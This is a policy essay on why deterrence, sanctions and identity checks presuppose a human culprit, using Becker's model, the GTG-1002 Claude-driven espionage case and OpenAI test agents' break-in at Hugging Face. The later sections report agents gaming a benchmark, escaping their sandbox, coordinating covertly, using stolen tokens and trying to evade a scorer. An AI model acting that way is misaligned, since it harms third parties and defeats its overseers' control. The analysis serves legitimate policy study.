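# Why deterrence, identity checks and punishment presuppose a human culprit behind AI harms

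## How threats and identity checks reach the person behind a harm

Societies prevent much deliberate harm by acting on the people who would cause it. Prosecutors threaten offenders with prison, governments freeze the assets of people and firms on sanctions lists, banks verify who their customers are, and online marketplaces publish ratings that steer buyers away from dishonest sellers. Governments and companies now apply the same tools to AI harms. For example, an AI company may close the account of a customer who uses its model to write fraudulent emails, and give the customer's name to the police.

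All of these tools presuppose a person behind the harm. That assumption becomes less safe with an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions on its own over many steps, such as running code, browsing or sending messages. An agent usually has a developer, the organisation that trained the AI model, and an operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent running. Either may have done nothing worse than make the agent or start it. A culprit is a person or organisation that intended a harm or that others can blame for it, and some harms that agents cause have no obvious culprit.

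### From a new capability to the damage it does

Threats and identity checks act in the middle of a longer sequence of events. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides that sequence into five steps so that policymakers can see where to interrupt it. "Development" is the building of an AI capability, and "diffusion" is its spread to various users. "Use" is when someone uses the system in a way that could cause harm, either intending the harm (misuse) or only running a worrying risk of it (accident). "Initial harm" is the harmful event that follows directly, and "impact" is the further damage.

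The running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent emails tailored to particular recipients. A company trains and releases a general-purpose model. A criminal uses the model to write such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, an employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's files. The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon, and more people die.

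Governments and developers can step in early by not building a capability or by limiting who gets it. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to become harder as training becomes cheaper. One estimate put the computing cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 4.6 million dollars or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They therefore urge more work on adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI capabilities that are already widely available. It takes three forms, which can be illustrated with phishing emails aimed at an arms manufacturer. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile, for example when the manufacturer hides its staff's contact details or the state makes a credible threat to punish phishers. Defence aims to make the emails fail once they are sent, through staff training, warning tools or a rule that a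 colleague must approve access to the most sensitive files. Remedy limits the harm once the criminal gets in, for example because the company had planted false documents among the real ones.

The threat of punishment thus belongs to the step of use, even though courts punish only after the harm. Bernardi and colleagues explain in a footnote that actual penalties make the threat credible, while the threat itself helps prevent harm earlier, by influencing someone who is still deciding whether to go ahead. In another footnote they concede that "operation" would be a more general word than "use", because in some cases of loss of control over AI "there need not be a 'user.'"

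Their examples show how much depends on that concession. Their avoidance measures against election manipulation include making interference a crime, and those against terrorist attacks on infrastructure include international agreements that help states prosecute the attackers. Their remaining example is a gradual loss of control, in which institutions increasingly hand decisions to AI systems because the systems seem efficient, and no individual intends any harm. For this case they list no criminal penalty, only limits on automating high-stakes decisions, human approval, audits, and powers to remove a harmful AI decision-maker. A regulator would still need penalties to enforce a limit on automation, but those penalties would apply to an institution's choice to automate, which is made by people.

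How far adaptation can go without a human adversary is open to dispute. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments should use the time between a dangerous capability first appearing and becoming widespread to strengthen their defences against bad actors. She is much less optimistic that this would help with loss of control, because people have long experience of powerful tools in bad hands but none of machines more capable than themselves. Her doubt does not necessarily extend to lesser failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

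Some defences also have a long record against harms that nobody intended. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay to the adaptation paper, gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits, seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags all contributed. Speed limits depend on drivers choosing to slow down, but airbags protect passengers no matter who caused the crash.

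### Punishment and denial

Military strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation after an act, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act hard to carry out. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND Corporation study of how states prevent invasions, gives troops near a threatened border as the typical case of denial, because they rule out a quick, easy conquest. Punishment need not involve the border at all and can consist of economic sanctions or diplomatic exclusion. Some classic theorists thought denial more persuasive, because an attacker can see the troops but has to guess whether the other side will retaliate. Schaub (2009) argued that denial reduces what an adversary expects to gain from defiance, while punishment increases what it expects to lose.

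Both forms of deterrence work by influencing somebody's decisions. The RAND researchers quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who held that deterrence depended on the "rationality and self-discipline on the part of the person to be deterred". People do not always have these qualities. The researchers count the leaders who took Japan to war in 1941 among those who went ahead despite plain risks.

Denial also differs from punishment in that, as the RAND researchers observe, its pure form may be indistinguishable from simple defence. A strong lock discourages a burglar who notices it, but it also stops one who doesn't, and it would stop a machine that reached the door by mistake.

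### Becker's rule

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, set out the calculation that a threat of punishment tries to influence. He assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility, meaning its average value to that person over all the ways it might turn out, exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

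EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the gain, f the penalty, p the probability of conviction, and U the value that the person places on a given sum. For someone indifferent to risk, U is just the money itself and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. If the alternative is to do nothing and gain nothing, the threat deters that person when the chance of getting caught times the penalty exceeds the gain.

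Suppose a fraud would bring in 10,000 dollars, the penalty is 100,000 dollars and the chance of getting caught is 20 per cent. The expected penalty is 20,000 dollars, so the fraud loses 10,000 dollars on average and a person who reasons this way won't commit it. At a 10 per cent chance, the expected penalty equals the gain. At 5 per cent, it is only 5,000 dollars, so the fraud is profitable on average and the state would have to raise the penalty above 200,000 dollars to restore the deterrent.

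Penalties have to leave room to punish worse acts more heavily. This limits how far they can be raised, even though raising them looks cheap because it needs no extra police. George Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, called the probability of punishment times the penalty a first approximation to what deters. He also noted that a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take 5,000.

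Now suppose an AI agent commits the same fraud without any person choosing it. For example, the operator asked the agent to collect overdue payments, and the agent began sending false invoices on its own. The gain, the penalty and the chance of detection are the same as before. But Becker's rule describes a comparison that somebody makes before acting, and nobody made that comparison before the false invoices went out. If a legislature raises the penalty for deliberate fraud to a million dollars, the intending fraudster's expected loss grows from 10,000 to 190,000 dollars, but the operator, who never contemplated fraud, has no reason to do anything differently.

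The operator did make other choices, such as whether to use an agent, which accounts to give it access to and how closely to watch it. Having to pay for the damage regardless of intent can change those choices, which is the purpose of liability rules. Denial also still works to some extent. If the payment system rejects nine out of ten false invoices, it cuts the fraudster's expected gain to 1,000 dollars. It also blocks the same share of the agent's false invoices, even though nobody weighed the expected gain from sending them.

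### Why the chance of getting caught matters most

In Becker's simplest case, the probability and size of a penalty are interchangeable. A 20 per cent chance of losing 100,000 dollars and a 40 per cent chance of losing 50,000 both cost an offender 20,000 dollars on average. Judges and police had long believed that probability deters more than size, and the early statistical studies Becker cites mostly supported this. He inferred that offenders like risk, because someone who likes to gamble would fear the 20 per cent chance of the larger penalty less.

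Later research has favoured certainty even more strongly. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin restates the conclusion of his 2013 review of the evidence, that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment that follows. Much of his argument on severity rests on five studies of imprisonment. In a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. California's "three strikes" law, under which people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for another, was associated with arrest rates about 20 per cent lower in that group, but its cost probably far exceeded the benefit. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Offending did not fall detectably among young people in Florida when they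 turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts. A study based on a national survey of youth found that young men thought jail more likely once they reached adulthood, by 5.2 percentage points for car theft, but found no convincing sign that they behaved differently.

Nagin concludes that making a long sentence longer adds little deterrence, perhaps none. Punishment still matters in his account, since the fine defaulters paid because they faced a real and unpleasant prospect of jail. He suggests that the certainty of being caught deters people partly through informal consequences, such as family disapproval and loss of standing, which an arrest can set off whatever the court later decides.

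Other scholars are more sceptical about deterrence. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) recalls that many studies had produced little consistent or strong evidence that legal punishments deter crime at all. It adds that people learn from getting away with something as well as from being caught. Nagin's five studies also concern individuals facing jail, so applying them to companies, or to hackers working from another country, is an extrapolation. Still, the direction of the evidence supports a role for identity checks. Someone who misuses an AI system from an anonymous account is unlikely to be caught, and heavier sentences do little to make up for that. Rules that tie the account to a name make capture more likely.

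### Intent, identity and response

Researchers commonly sort the harms that AI agents cause into those from malicious use, faulty delegation and goals the agent formed itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes the similar categories of misuse, mistakes and misalignment, along with structural risks. Lawmakers and companies designed their threats of punishment and identity checks for malicious use.

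Whether such a tool can work on a given harm depends on three things: whether anyone intended the harm, whether anyone can identify a responsible party, and whether that party can change its conduct in response to a threat. In an ordinary fraud, all three tend to be true together, because the person who planned it is also the person the police look for and the person who fears prison. With agents, one can be true without the others.

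*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an operator who sends an agent to browse the web. The agent reads a page on which an attacker has planted instructions (a technique called prompt injection) and begins sending data to the attacker. The owner of the affected system can trace the requests to the operator's account, and the operator remains answerable for the session. But even a perfect identity check would identify the operator, not the attacker who intended the theft.

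In other cases the people involved may be easy to find, but blame is hard to assign. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. The paper lists four candidates for fault: the requester, the agent, the framework developers who gave it unrestricted command-line access, and the company whose training left the model open to this kind of pressure. When an agent's behaviour comes from its training, there may not even be a requester. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites a version of ChatGPT that learned to flatter users because positive responses earned it rewards, and went on to encourage dangerous ideas. The company that trained it was known, but no human had asked for the behaviour.

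The person responsible for an agent can be known and still be unable to respond to threats or punishment. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent's owner may die while the agent keeps running. A court may know the owner's name, but a dead owner can't respond. A company with no money left to lose is in much the same position.

### What each tool needs

Prosecution has the most requirements. Most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty mental state such as intent, knowledge or recklessness (knowingly running a serious and unjustified risk). The state must also identify a defendant and bring them before a court, and the threat of prosecution prevents harm only if people in the defendant's position can take it into account. Prison can also prevent harm without relying on anyone's response to the threat, because it keeps the convicted person away from further victims,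 an effect that Nagin and other criminologists call incapacitation. But imprisoning an operator does not protect further victims from an AI agent that keeps running on a rented server.

To impose sanctions, a government mainly needs to identify the target. It can usually freeze a party's assets and forbid others to trade with it by administrative order, without first proving a crime to a jury. The threat of sanctions works only on a party that has something to lose and can change course, so anyone proposing to sanction an AI system itself has to show that the system meets both conditions. Sanctions also work by denying a party resources. A hacking group that cannot move money has trouble paying for servers, whether or not its members regret what they did.

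Know-your-customer rules require a business to verify who its customers are and to watch for suspicious use. They need only an identifiable customer. Banks have long been subject to them, and policymakers have proposed similar duties for cloud computing providers, which rent out the machines that AI systems run on. The checks support punishment by raising the chance that a wrongdoer is caught, and they support denial when the business turns a customer away. But an honest operator passes them easily, and if their agent later goes wrong, it does so from a verified account. The check then gives someone a way to contact the operator and have the agent switched off, which is valuable while the harm is still going on.

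Reputation systems don't require proof of intent, and often don't require a legal name. They need a lasting identity, so that a party's past conduct affects its later dealings, and a party that wants those dealings. Where both exist, the pressure can be strong. Nagin thinks that informal consequences like lost standing may far exceed the formal penalty, and *What Deters and Why* cites the historian Paul Schroeder, who found that fear of losing status and a voice among the great powers often restrained reckless states in nineteenth-century Europe. A company whose agent pesters or cheats people will lose customers even if it meant no harm, so it has reason to supervise the agent better. Someone who can open a new account for free has much less reason to care. And if no person or company stands behind an agent's account, nobody loses business when its rating falls.

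## A hacking campaign run by people: the GTG-1002 case

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected hackers using its model, Claude, to break into the networks of companies and governments. It published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The case became known for how much of the hacking the AI did, but people ran the campaign from start to finish, so it is a fair test of what bans, criminal charges and sanctions can achieve when there is a human culprit.

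### What the people decided

The group's operators used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software on its own. They chose roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Most of the hacking software was freely available and made for security testing. The group itself built a system that connected these programs to Claude and ran many tasks at once.

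Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, finding weaknesses, trying stolen passwords and sorting the data. In a shorter announcement with the same title, the company said that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. They picked the target, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and decided which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic described, the AI worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. In another, the AI spent two to six hours in a database, then a person took five to twenty minutes to choose what to copy.

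Those few minutes would matter a great deal in court, because someone who reads a plan for a break-in and tells the system to proceed intends the break-in. A prosecutor with the records would have little trouble proving mens rea. People also had to check the AI's output, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or "secrets" that anyone could look up. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks at the time.

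### Bans and warnings

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models, testified under oath on 17 December 2025. According to the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. He said it had also given technical traces of the attacks to partners, including other AI developers, to help them look for the same group.

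An account ban is closer to denial than to punishment. Anthropic did not have to name anyone, prove intent or wait for a court, and the ban worked equally well on a hacker in any country. But the bans could not repair damage outside Anthropic's systems. The company found signs that the group had already handed other teams lasting access to some victims' networks. A network's owner has to close that kind of back door and can do so only after learning that it exists, so notifying victims was at least as useful as banning accounts.

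A banned user can also come back. GTG-1002 had used many accounts, and other users have opened far more. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of using over 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's capabilities. Other attackers use stolen access instead of opening accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid service, so that their traffic looks like the customer's. One politically motivated campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. If Anthropic blocks a stolen key, it also cuts off the customer, and a thief with more keys can switch to another.

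No published study appears to follow banned users to see what they do next. The closest is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), in which three Anthropic researchers studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Using a score that combines the user's threat profile, the AI's contribution and the possible damage, they rated 33 per cent of users as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Because every account in the sample was banned, the figures cannot show how many people the prospect of a ban deterred, but they give no sign that those who were not deterred became more cautious.

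It is unclear what GTG-1002 has done since. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, does not include the label in its list of groups for Anthropic's September 2026 report. This is weak evidence that the group has stopped, because the list also omits a Russian group that the report describes at length. GTG-1002 could have returned under another label or moved to another company's model. The group's method has spread, though. Anthropic found it in every class of attacker that it investigated up to August 2026, from state services to individuals working alone.

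### Who was behind it

Bans did not require knowing who the hackers were, but charges and sanctions did. Security researchers soon complained that Anthropic had not explained why it blamed China and had published no prompts, logs or indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as server addresses, that let others recognise an attack). The security news site BleepingComputer reported these complaints on 14 November 2025, according to a summary on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), a Japanese site that logs corporate controversies. Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's request for technical information. China's foreign ministry called the accusation baseless. Also on 14 November, Anthropic corrected its announcement, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests at the attack's peak, often several per second.

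Graham answered some of this in testimony a month later. He said Anthropic had high confidence in its attribution because of technical evidence from the network the hackers used to hide their location, the overlap between their targets and known targets of the Chinese Communist Party, and their working habits. They kept to the Chinese working day, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays. These habits suggest that they lived in China, but don't indicate who paid them. The choice of targets is more direct evidence of state sponsorship, but a freelance group hoping to sell to the state might choose the same ones. Graham also said Anthropic had shared its indicators with partners, which partly answers the complaint that it had published none. The evidence still comes only from Anthropic, as does the later claim by Guru and colleagues that GTG-1002 broke into government and critical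 infrastructure targets in several countries.

Governments also make mistakes in such announcements, even though they have more sources than a company does. In August 2026 the US Justice Department announced that Chinese hackers had claimed victims across the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA. *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the revised version called these bodies targets and said the hackers had breached only some of them.

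Even a sound attribution to a state-sponsored group does not give a prosecutor a defendant. Anthropic has not publicly named any member of GTG-1002. It came closer with a different group, described in its September 2026 report as Chinese-speaking operators probably living in Changsha. It identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. People who run AI agents can leave enough traces for a company to learn a good deal about them, but they may still live where no American court can reach them.

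### Charges without a trial

As of October 2026, no public indictment of anyone in GTG-1002 is known, but the United States has charged many other state hackers. Logan (2019), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, counted 60 people indicted for state-sponsored hacking between 2009 and 2018: 24 from China, 24 from Iran, 11 from Russia and one from North Korea. Prosecutors charged 40 of them in 2018 alone. The Internet Governance Project's *Are indictments in absentia an effective deterrent for cyber attacks* (2019) lists 39 indictments issued since 2014 against hackers who were not in American custody, 14 against state-backed hackers and 25 against ordinary cyber criminals. Critics of the policy point out that such defendants very rarely appear in court.

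For a hacker who stays at home, the probability of conviction in Becker's rule is therefore close to zero, and a heavier penalty hardly changes the expected punishment. But the accused can no longer travel safely to countries that would hand them over, and may lose the chance to work abroad. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2019) reported that charges had led to some arrests, though these were the exception, and thought that charges might deter individual hackers from working for particular states. AI may weaken that effect. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. A state that needs one willing hacker instead of eleven can more easily manage when others refuse.

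The Carnegie researchers also concluded that most of these documents are "speaking indictments", which prosecutors write largely to tell the public how an operation worked. Other scholars also treat deterrence as only one purpose among several. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), a study of charges against hackers from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria, describes the various aims the United States can pursue with such charges. Machtiger (2022) analysed every indictment of state hackers made public by then, sorted them by the hackers' status, the operation's goal, the target and the crimes charged, and proposed a framework for deciding when an indictment is worthwhile. Such analysis shows whom the government charges and for what, but measuring deterrence would also require an estimate of how much hacking would have happened without the charges, and indictments contain no information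 about that.

Researchers can at least look at what a group did after its members were charged. The clearest example is APT28, a unit of Russian military intelligence also called Fancy Bear or Pawn Storm. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which catalogues hacking groups, records that the United States indicted five officers associated with it in 2018. The following year, the security company CrowdStrike found that the activities of several indicted state groups, including Fancy Bear, showed no signs of declining, according to TechTarget. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) reports that the group began that year with an attack through a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft Office. The charges did not stop the unit. They may have slowed it, or led some officers to leave and be replaced, but one group's record over time cannot distinguish between those possibilities.

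### Sanctions and the sponsoring state

Sanctions can be imposed on hackers abroad without bringing them to court, but a freeze on foreign assets may barely affect an intelligence officer who is paid at home in local currency. No sanctions against GTG-1002 are publicly known.

The suppliers that hackers depend on are easier to hurt. Help Net Security's *Sanctions won't stop cyberattacks, but they can still "bite"* reports that a group studying the question judged sanctions most effective against companies that host hackers' servers, services that disguise cryptocurrency payments, and private contractors with business abroad, because these depend on the legitimate world economy. The group also found that sanctions work better when combined with diplomatic pressure, indictments and shared intelligence. GTG-1002 would have offered fewer such targets than most hacking groups, since it relied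 on free software. It plainly needed access to Claude, though, and Anthropic withdrew that without waiting for a government to act.

Inconsistent enforcement may weaken the threat further. In *Washington Uses Sanctions and Indictments Inconsistently When Combating Malicious Cyber Activity* (2020), Logan's think tank compared how often the United States had used sanctions and indictments against China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It found uneven use and argued that this might reduce deterrence, because hackers could not expect the same consequences for the same conduct. It did not measure later attacks, so the effect on deterrence is an inference.

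Studies of sanctions also face a selection problem. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions* covers cases in which governments imposed sanctions over alleged attacks between states, and it explicitly excludes cases in which they only threatened them. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so a sample of imposed sanctions contains mainly failures of deterrence and could make sanctions look weaker than they are.

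The best-known apparent success was a threat of this kind. In 2014 the United States indicted Chinese military hackers, and China stopped taking part in a joint working group on cyber issues. In 2015, with sanctions threatened and President Xi Jinping about to visit Washington, China arrested some hackers on a list supplied by the US government, according to The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Indictments*. The two countries then promised not to hack each other's private companies. According to *Attribution by Indictment*, reports showed a fall in Chinese theft of trade secrets after 2014, but the cause remained unclear and claims of success were premature. If Anthropic is right about who sponsored GTG-1002, the promise did not hold, since the group's targets ten years later included large technology companies.

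The 2015 arrests still show that these tools require more than a human culprit. American investigators had to identify particular hackers before they could hand over a list, but the people on it were in China, and only the Chinese government could arrest them. It did so when it had a state visit to protect and sanctions to avoid. Even if investigators learned the name of every operator in GTG-1002, they would depend on the same government, and they would have to find something it wanted more than the stolen data.

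## A hack nobody ordered: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. Ten days after the break-in began, OpenAI publicly named itself as the source. Unlike the hackers behind GTG-1002, OpenAI is an American company that American courts can easily reach. It also has plenty of money and a reputation to protect, so it can respond to a threat of punishment. But nobody there had told the agents to break in, and existing law handles such cases poorly.

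### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known security flaw in a program. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden behind the program's defences. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment designed to have no connection to the internet or to the company's other systems. It also switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do.

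*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. Some had impossible tasks because the flaw in their program could not be exploited. These agents tended to look for ways to cheat, and came across traces of other agents working in parallel while doing so. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a figure OpenAI confirmed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*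 (2026).

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) attributed roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face by using login tokens that some of its users had left exposed online and exploiting weaknesses in the platform's own systems. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted at length in *More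 on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions, including the agents' preparations from 9 July. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test.

Hugging Face, in its timeline, and OpenAI (2026), in its first announcement on 21 July, both inferred that the agents were after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and concluded instead that the attack was mainly a search for information about how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they had little need of an answer key. But in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would read the transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators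 could tell, OpenAI had built no such check. OpenAI had asked the agents for a high score, and on either account they pursued it by means OpenAI had forbidden.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee, but they accepted free use of its models, worth roughly 400,000 dollars. They relied heavily on AI agents to go through the transcripts, though they said the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators wrote that it had made no important cuts beyond those they noted. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited them to events around the attack. Their assignment did not cover the conduct of OpenAI's staff, so public evidence of what people at OpenAI knew, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

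### Finding out whose agents they were

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate worrying signals from routine ones, detected the break-in from a combination of signals. The company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the machines they had controlled and replaced the stolen credentials. It announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the intrusion from end to end. It had reported the matter to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model had powered the agents.

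Checks on customers' identities would have misled investigators. The agents had logged in with tokens belonging to Hugging Face users who had nothing to do with the attack, stored files in an account belonging to another company's customer, and worked from an application that a third party was running on a cloud service. Each account had an owner who could in principle be identified, but the worst any of those owners had done was leave something unsecured.

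OpenAI did not at first suspect its own agents. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July its security software flagged a later ExploitGym run, in which agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in the outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Tracing the breach to OpenAI's agents depended on records that both companies had kept and on OpenAI's willingness to compare them.

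### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking in the United States. According to the official text on govinfo, one of its offences covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. A protected computer is, roughly, any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which includes almost anything connected to the internet.

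The July events easily meet most of these elements. The agents accessed Hugging Face's servers without authorisation, since they used other people's login tokens and exploited flaws in the platform. They obtained information, including private datasets, source code and credentials. The servers count as protected computers because Hugging Face serves its customers over the internet.

The word "intentionally" in the Act makes prosecution difficult. The Act applies to people and organisations, so a prosecutor cannot charge an AI agent and would have to show that OpenAI, or someone who works there, intentionally accessed Hugging Face's servers. Courts usually look for a company's intent in the intentions of its employees, and OpenAI's employees intended to run a test in a closed environment. A person can commit this offence by means of software, as the operators of GTG-1002 did when they approved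 each break-in, but nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or approved an attack on it.

The prosecutor would also have to be ready to prove that the defendant was "aware of the facts that made the defendant's access ..." at the time, according to Justice Department guidance quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI says its staff first found evidence connecting their agents with the break-in on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues, however, found agents that joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. These acknowledgements would be strong evidence of awareness if an employee had written them in an email, but they came from the agents.

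At a hearing at the end of September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested to senators taking any of the long reports on the incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt." The substitution changes none of the actions and adds only a person who decided to take them. It shows how serious the conduct was, but a prosecutor could not produce such a person.

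Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asked why the government wasn't charging OpenAI, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, which had also been an experiment that escaped the lab. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled many computers. He said he had not meant to do any damage, but a jury convicted him, and an appeals court upheld the verdict because the Act required only that he intend the unauthorised access. A prosecutor must still prove that someone intended the access. Morris had designed his worm to enter computers he had no right to use, whereas OpenAI had designed its sandbox to keep the agents in.

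Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an AFP story in The Straits Times, he said the company or individual would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and building or prompting the system anyway. That is a demanding version of recklessness, close to what criminal lawyers call knowledge. Ordinary recklessness would not be enough under this Act, which punishes people who recklessly damage a computer only if they also accessed it intentionally and without authorisation.

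Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. He was also unsure that amending it would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral about technology.

### Whether a repeat would be knowing

Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it hadn't known its agents might behave this way. After a second, third or fourth incident, he thinks it unlikely that anyone could deny acting knowingly. Other companies have now been warned, and Anthropic revealed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three websites during tests.

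OpenAI had warnings of its own before July. On 13 May an agent in a training run used an exposed Hugging Face login token to look for a file. On 26 May agents used six more such tokens to create a repository on the platform, and around the same time an internal team saw agents using the message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they saw no need to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. Staff took the service offline and blocked the flaws they had found, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

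Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the message board's significance.

This history makes it hard for OpenAI to claim complete surprise, and it strengthens Kajunju's argument. But knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that they are breaking into a particular company's servers, and the Justice Department's guidance concerns the facts of the access on trial. Knowledge of a general danger usually supports a finding of recklessness or negligence. American courts also treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as though they knew it, but OpenAI's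 staff did look into the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, so their errors seem closer to misjudgement. Kajunju acknowledged that applying the Act to hacks by agents could be complicated.

### Why OpenAI is not liable as an employer

Vicarious liability, a civil law rule that seems to fit better, doesn't apply to AI agents. The rule makes an employer pay for the wrongs its employees commit in their work, however carefully it hired and supervised them. Weil explained the problem in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, an opinion piece from the week of OpenAI's announcement. The employer is liable only if the employee breached a legal duty. An AI agent is not an employee and has no legal duties to breach, so there is no wrong for the company to answer for.

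Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks OpenAI would probably be liable if the law did give AI systems such duties. He compares the case to a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm by handling him too roughly at the door, but not if the bouncer leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were like the bouncer at the door, because they were trying to get the high score that the company had set as their goal. If an agent instead pursued a goal it had acquired by accident in training, the company would probably not be liable, so even this change in the law would leave out some of the cases that worry safety researchers most.

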